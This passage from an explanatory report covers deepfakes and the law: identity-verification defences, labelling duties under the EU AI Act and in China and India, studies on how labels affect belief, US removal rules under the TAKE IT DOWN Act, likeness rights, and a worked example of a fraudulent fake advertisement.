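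These checks exclude some honest people. An old phone may not support attestation, and some owners modify their phones for legitimate reasons. Someone who applies on a library computer may have no way to pass.

Device checks can also intrude on privacy. Device fingerprinting, which NIST recommends as a defense against large-scale fraud, combines details of a device's hardware and software into an identifier. The same identifier could help a company follow a person between services. NIST requires a privacy risk assessment before a provider introduces any fraud check. It also requires explicit consent to collect biometrics and a public policy on deleting them. Deletion matters because people can't change their face, as they can a password, if the data is stolen.

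### Signed documents and other proof

A cryptographic identity document, such as a passport with a chip or a digital driving licence, contains data signed by the issuing authority. The provider can verify the signature instead of judging a photograph of the document, the step that did so badly in RIVR.

The signature proves that the document is authentic, but a thief could be holding it. The provider still has to check that the applicant is the document's owner, and a deepfake of the owner would match a signed portrait as well as an unsigned one. Applicants also need a suitable document and usually a phone that can read or store it.

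NIST also accepts ways to link an applicant to a claimed identity without using a face. The applicant can sign in to an existing bank account, report the amount of a tiny deposit made to it, or return a code sent to a confirmed phone number or postal address. But a criminal may have taken over the account or phone number, and a letter takes days. These methods are also of little use to someone without a bank account or a fixed address. NIST no longer accepts answers to personal questions as proof of identity, although providers may still use them as an additional fraud check.

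### Help from a person

When the normal process can't handle an applicant's case, a person needs to decide it. NIST recommends offering trusted referees who are trained to do this. It says the people who may need one include disabled people, older people, homeless people, victims of identity theft and those with limited access to devices. Someone who knows the applicant can also vouch for them, but must first prove their own identity to at least the same standard.

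A referee who works by video can be shown the same deepfakes as the software. If the check takes place at an office or a controlled kiosk, the applicant no longer controls the camera, which makes injection much harder. This also costs more in staff and premises, and it may mean a long journey for the people who already found the remote check hardest to use.

Impostors could fail the face scan on purpose to reach an easier fallback, so NIST requires each route to offer comparable assurance overall. It also requires controls against collusion, because a dishonest staff member can approve an impostor without any deepfake.

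## Applying the law on labelling, removal and likeness

Someone who finds a fake video of themselves may want it labelled as fake, taken down by the platform or compensated for by its maker. Separate laws cover labelling, removal and compensation, and they put duties on different parties. In the United States, a platform has 48 hours to remove a sexual deepfake after a valid request, but no federal law sets such a deadline for a fake investment advertisement.

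### Who has to label a deepfake in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. A provider, which offers a generator under its own name, must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. A deployer, which uses a generator professionally, must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets these duties, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

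Viewers must be able to notice the label without any special tool, so a deployer can't rely on the hidden watermark or provenance record that the generator added. A notice in the terms of use doesn't count either. The label has to appear by the time a viewer first sees the deepfake, for example at the start of a video. If people are likely to start watching partway through, the deployer should repeat it.

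The legal definition of a deepfake is wider than the usual one. It covers realistic objects, places and events, and the Commission also includes people who don't exist but plausibly could. The maker's intentions are irrelevant, so a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on a good year is a deepfake even if nobody means to deceive them. Colour correction and noise reduction normally don't turn a genuine video into a deepfake.

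Several groups have no duty to label, or a lighter one:

- Private individuals are exempt if they act in a purely personal capacity, even when they post deepfakes on social media. Someone who regularly earns money from such videos is not exempt.
- Platforms that only host other people's deepfakes are not deployers. The Commission encourages them to keep existing marks and labels.
- Makers of evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works still have to disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work.
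- Authorities don't have to label deepfakes that the law allows them to use against crime.

The final guidelines are clearer than the draft about the exemption for private individuals. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, read the draft to mean that an individual might have to label a public deepfake on a matter of public interest. The final guidelines list personal deepfakes on social media as exempt, without an exception for matters of public interest.

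There is also an exception for material that a person has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for, but it applies only to text, so a newspaper still has to label a deepfake that its editor has approved. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes final voluntary 'Code of Practice'* (2026) combines the rules for text and deepfakes, which gives the impression that human review can excuse an unlabelled deepfake.

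Free, open-source generators have to comply too. But the rules cover complete AI systems, so a developer who publishes only a component, such as a trained model without the software to use it, may have no duty to mark anything. A company that builds the model into an app becomes the provider. This leaves a gap when people assemble the parts at home, which some can do with the public talking-head models of 2026.

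### Dates, fines and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generators already on the market until December 2 to start marking their output. That extension has now ended. Deployers got no extension, but they don't have to label deepfakes made before August 2, so an unlabelled clip from before that date may be lawful.

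The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company or lower for a small one. The maximum is therefore €30 million for a company with a turnover of €1 billion, and €60,000 for a small business with a turnover of €2 million.

A voluntary code of practice published on June 10, 2026, sets out ways to comply. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes a section for providers, a section for deployers and an optional EU icon in three variants. According to Garina, no single marking technique meets all the legal requirements, so the code encourages providers to combine several. The law firm Philip Lee explains that deployers who sign the code must review substantiated reports of missing or wrong labels and correct mistakes promptly.

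The Commission and the AI Board, which represents member states, have since judged the code adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the avatar company Synthesia, according to the European Commission (2026). Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate but doesn't guarantee it. Companies that don't sign can comply in other ways, but should expect more questions from regulators.

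### Labelling in China and India

China gives platforms a much larger role. Its *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since September 1, 2025, require generators to add both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. A national standard requires the text of a video's visible label to be at least 5% as tall as the picture's shorter side, or 54 pixels on a 1920 × 1080 video, and to stay on the screen for at least two seconds.

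A Chinese platform has to check each upload for the hidden label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the content to be synthetic, the platform says it may be AI-generated. If neither is present but the platform detects other traces of AI, it can label it as suspected AI-generated content. The system relies partly on detectors, which raise false alarms, but the different wordings let viewers distinguish a confirmed label from a guess.

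Users must declare synthetic content when they post it, and there is no general exemption for private individuals. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge labels. However, a provider may supply a file without a visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling. The provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

India's amended Information Technology Rules took effect on February 20, 2026. They cover synthetic audio and video that looks or sounds real, but exclude routine editing in good faith. Services that let people make such material must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social platforms must also ask uploaders whether their material is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer and label synthetic material. The government dropped a draft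 requirement that the label fill at least 10% of the picture.

| | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | The professional user adds it | The provider adds it, and the person who posts the content declares it | The service that makes the content adds it, and large platforms label uploads |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required where technically feasible |
| Platforms that host the content | No labelling duty under the AI Act | Must check for marks and warn viewers | Large platforms must ask, check and label |
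| Private individuals | Exempt | Must declare synthetic content | Must declare it on large platforms |

Very large platforms in the EU have a separate duty under the Digital Services Act (DSA) to reduce serious risks from their services. The DSA lists prominent labels on deceptive video as one way to do this, and these labels can also apply to fakes made without AI.

### Whether labels change what viewers believe

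A viewer can accept that a video is fake and still be influenced by it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in three online experiments with a total of 673 participants, reported in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a deepfake of a person confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and some first saw a warning that the video was fake. Most still relied on the confession when they answered questions about the person's guilt, including many who said they believed the warning. The researchers couldn't rule out that their framing of the task encouraged participants to use the video.

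Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (2024), Altay and Gilardi showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. The label "AI-generated" made people rate headlines as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false". It may differ for video, but the result suggests that people treat a label about how something was made as a mild warning about its truth.

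A missing label may also mislead people. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to judge the false headlines without warnings as slightly more accurate. If the same happens with video, labels on honest makers' deepfakes could make a fraudster's unlabelled one look more trustworthy.

Two of the largest signatories of the EU code have raised a related concern. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces 3 turnover fines in 5 days*, Meta warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people", and Google warned about added regulatory complexity. Both companies have a commercial interest in simpler rules, but the experiments give some reason to prefer a few specific labels to many general ones. A viewer learns more from "The speaker never said these words" than from "made with AI",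 which could also describe a harmless lighting change.

### Removal under the TAKE IT DOWN Act

A label does little for someone shown in a sexual deepfake, who usually wants the video removed. The main American law on removal, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), covers real intimate images published without consent as well as "digital forgeries", its term for realistic fakes. A fake counts only if a reasonable person couldn't tell it from an authentic picture of the individual.

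The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* explains that the law has a criminal part and a part for platforms. The criminal part, which has applied since May 19, 2025, bans knowingly publishing a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent if the publisher intends to cause harm or does cause it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. If the deepfake shows a child, consent is irrelevant, but prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum is then three years. Threatening to publish can also be a crime, which matters in blackmail cases.

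Platforms had another year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to offer a way to request removal. A valid request must contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image or video
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that they didn't consent to its publication
- contact details

The platform then has 48 hours to take the material down and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies it knows of. A cropped or mirrored copy may not count as identical, so the person may need to send another request for each version they find.

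The duty covers services that mainly provide a forum for users' content. *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says this probably includes messaging and gaming platforms as well as social media, but that it is unclear how broadly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) will interpret this definition. Email providers are exempt. Platforms can face civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026).

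The FTC (2026) opened a complaints website on the day the platform rules took effect. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a sexual one. It told the companies that they appeared to have no proper removal process. The letters show only where the FTC is focusing its attention, because a warning letter is neither a penalty nor a finding that a company broke the law. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) told victims to report any platform that had not acted after 48 hours. It helps to keep a copy of the request and a note of when it was sent.

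Federal prosecutors have also used the Act's criminal provisions. Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) relays an account of numerous prosecutions that cite the Act, some of which raise serious questions.

The EU has gone further and restricted the tools. Since December 2, 2026, nobody may market an AI system in the EU that is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also applies to a general-purpose generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Nobody may use any system for this purpose either. Like the American law, the ban doesn't cover every humiliating picture. It doesn't apply to a fake that shows someone in a bathing suit, with no intimate parts visible and no sexual activity.

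### Why a fraudulent fake can fall outside

The TAKE IT DOWN Act defines a digital forgery as an intimate depiction, so the 48-hour removal duty depends on sexual content, not on how much harm a fake does. The duty therefore doesn't cover a perfect imitation of a finance director asking for $25 million or a fake news clip in which a minister recommends an investment.

A 1996 law known as Section 230 also gives American platforms broad protection from lawsuits over what their users post. Most large platforms ban scams and impersonation in their terms and may remove a fraudulent fake quickly, but they do this mostly by choice.

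Fraud that uses a deepfake is still a crime. The federal wire fraud law covers schemes to obtain money by deception over electronic networks, whatever form the deception takes, and carries a maximum sentence of 20 years. An FTC rule has also prohibited people from posing as a business or government agency since April 2024. The FTC proposed that year to extend the rule to the impersonation of private individuals.

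These laws punish the impostor but don't require a platform to take down a video by a certain time. That could change for advertisements. Newsroom America (2026) reports that in September the FTC asked for comments on whether to update its impersonation rule, or take other action, to address how platforms optimise advertising. An advertising system that learns who responds to a scam can show it to the people most likely to fall for it.

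### Rights over a face and a voice

Copyright gives little help to a person shown in a deepfake, because nobody owns copyright in their own face and the photographer usually owns the copyright in a portrait. Denmark's government therefore proposed in 2025 to add a right to its Copyright Act that would let people object when someone publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without consent, whether or not the imitation is sexual or damages their reputation. The right would last until 50 years after the person's death. Parody, satire and social criticism would generally remain legal.

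The Danish government hoped to bring the change to its Copyright Act into force on March 31, 2026. Nobody can sue under the change until it is in force, so anyone who wants to rely on it needs to check that parliament has adopted it and that it appears in the current Act. Even then, it would apply only in Denmark.

In the United States, the NO FAKES bill, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar federal right. People could control realistic digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and their heirs could keep that control for up to 70 years after their death. A living person could license the right for no more than ten years at a time, which should protect young performers from signing away their likeness for life.

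The bill would also create a removal process that gives platforms some protection from lawsuits if they take down unauthorised replicas after a notice and keep identical copies from returning. A company could be liable for a product designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas, which might include a face-swap program sold to scammers. News, documentary, satire and parody would be exempt in many cases. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

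Americans depend on state law. Many states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people object to the commercial use of their name or likeness. In 2024, Tennessee extended its version to cover imitations of a person's voice. These laws work best against advertisements and are often less useful against non-commercial fakes.

China already has a version of the right that Denmark and the United States have been debating. Its Civil Code, in force since 2021, forbids using information technology to forge a person's likeness in violation of their rights, and it gives the voice similar protection. A person can sue even if the forger made no money.

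### One fake advertisement in three jurisdictions

Suppose a fraud group outside Europe animates a publicity photograph of Maja Holm, a Danish television economist invented for this example. The resulting video appears to show her recommending a worthless investment. The group pays a large social platform to show the video in Denmark, the United States and India.

| Question | Denmark, under EU law | United States | India |
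|---|---|---|---|
| Who must label it? | The fraud group | Nobody, under any general federal law | The service that made it and the platform |
| Who must remove it? | The platform, promptly after a clear notice that it is illegal | Nobody within a fixed time | The platform, within two hours of Holm's complaint |
| Whom can Holm sue? | The fraud group, and possibly the platform if it ignores her notice | The fraud group, and possibly the platform | The fraud group, and she can ask a court to order removal |

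In Denmark, the fraud group counts as a deployer, because it used AI for business and intended the video to reach people in the EU. The generator's provider also had to put a hidden mark in the video. The platform didn't make the video, so the AI Act doesn't require the platform to label it. Under the DSA, however, a platform that knows about illegal content and doesn't act promptly can lose its protection from liability. Holm should therefore say in her notice exactly where the video is and why it is illegal. The AI Act lets her complain to a regulator, but for compensation she would need data protection law or Danish law on the use of a person's image.

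In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't help her, because the video isn't sexual. She could sue the fraud group under a state right of publicity or for false endorsement, if she can find out who they are. Suing the platform is harder. Section 230 doesn't block intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as intellectual property. Advertisements may be a special case. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest continue a lawsuit against Meta over scam advertisements that used his likeness.

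India's rules, as written, require the fastest removal. The 2026 amendments cut the deadline from 24 hours to two for both intimate images and electronic impersonation, including altered pictures of a person. Indian courts have also protected famous people. In 2023, the Delhi High Court ordered websites and others to stop using the actor Anil Kapoor's image and voice without permission, including in AI-generated material.

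Slightly different facts would change the answers. If the video were sexual, the American platform would have 48 hours to remove it. If one of Holm's friends had made it as a joke and posted it without payment, the AI Act would not require the friend to label it, but the friend would have to declare it on a Chinese platform. If a comedy programme had made it to mock her forecasts, the EU's lighter rule on satire would apply, as long as viewers could easily tell it was a joke.

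People who lost money in the scam have separate claims for fraud. None of the rules on labels or likeness would return their money.

### Satire and the problem of labels

Satirists object that a label can ruin a joke, and that officials will have to decide what counts as satire. A Californian law on election deepfakes, for example, allowed parody only if the maker labelled it in large letters. Christopher Kohls, who had made a mock campaign video of Kamala Harris, challenged the law in court. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of it, noting that the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls' video.

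The EU lets the maker choose a label that doesn't interfere with the work. The Commission gives the example of an image that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock his policies. But the humour has to be evident to the audience, and if a video mixes satire with information, the normal labelling rule applies. This could affect the many satirical programmes that also report the news. Garina notes that the code doesn't explain in detail what the lighter label should look like, so cautious broadcasters may use a more prominent label than they need to.

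### Removing too much

The 48-hour rule encourages platforms to remove material without checking it carefully. Suppose a platform thinks a request has only a 2% chance of being valid. If every mistake led to the maximum penalty, leaving the post up would have an expected cost of about $1,060 (0.02 × $53,088), far more than most posts are worth to the platform. The real expected cost is much lower because the FTC won't pursue every mistake. But taking down the wrong post costs the platform almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith.

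The Act gives the person who posted the material no right to appeal and sets no specific penalty for a false request. The criminal part makes an exception for matters of public concern, which generally have more protection under the First Amendment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The removal part has no such exception, so a politician could use it against genuine, newsworthy footage.

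The Act's supporters can reasonably defend a fast deadline, because the Act covers only intimate images, a small share of what people post, and a few days' delay can do permanent damage to a victim. But these reasons don't justify denying the person who posted the material an appeal afterwards. Platforms could keep the 48-hour limit and correct mistakes on appeal. The case for an appeal would be even stronger under a law like NO FAKES, which would cover far more political and artistic speech.

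Bans on tools raise a similar problem. In July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology. Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law, condemns such apps but argues that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. The EU's ban is narrower. It covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and it excuses providers of general-purpose tools who take reasonable precautions. These limits make the ban easier to defend, although a small developer may find it hard to know which precautions are enough.

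### Offenders abroad

Most of these laws are weakest against organised fraud. The AI Act formally applies to a foreign group that posts deepfakes for people in the EU to see, but a regulator can't easily fine unidentified people in a country that may not cooperate. A criminal who already risks 20 years in prison for fraud is also unlikely to add a label to avoid a fine.

Governments can still act against some of the businesses that offenders depend on. A fraud group needs somewhere to advertise, a way to receive money and often a software supplier. The US Justice Department, for example, seized infrastructure from the Huione group, whose marketplace had served sellers of face-swap software. Advertising platforms may be an even better target, because they know who paid for an advertisement or can refuse to show it until they find out.
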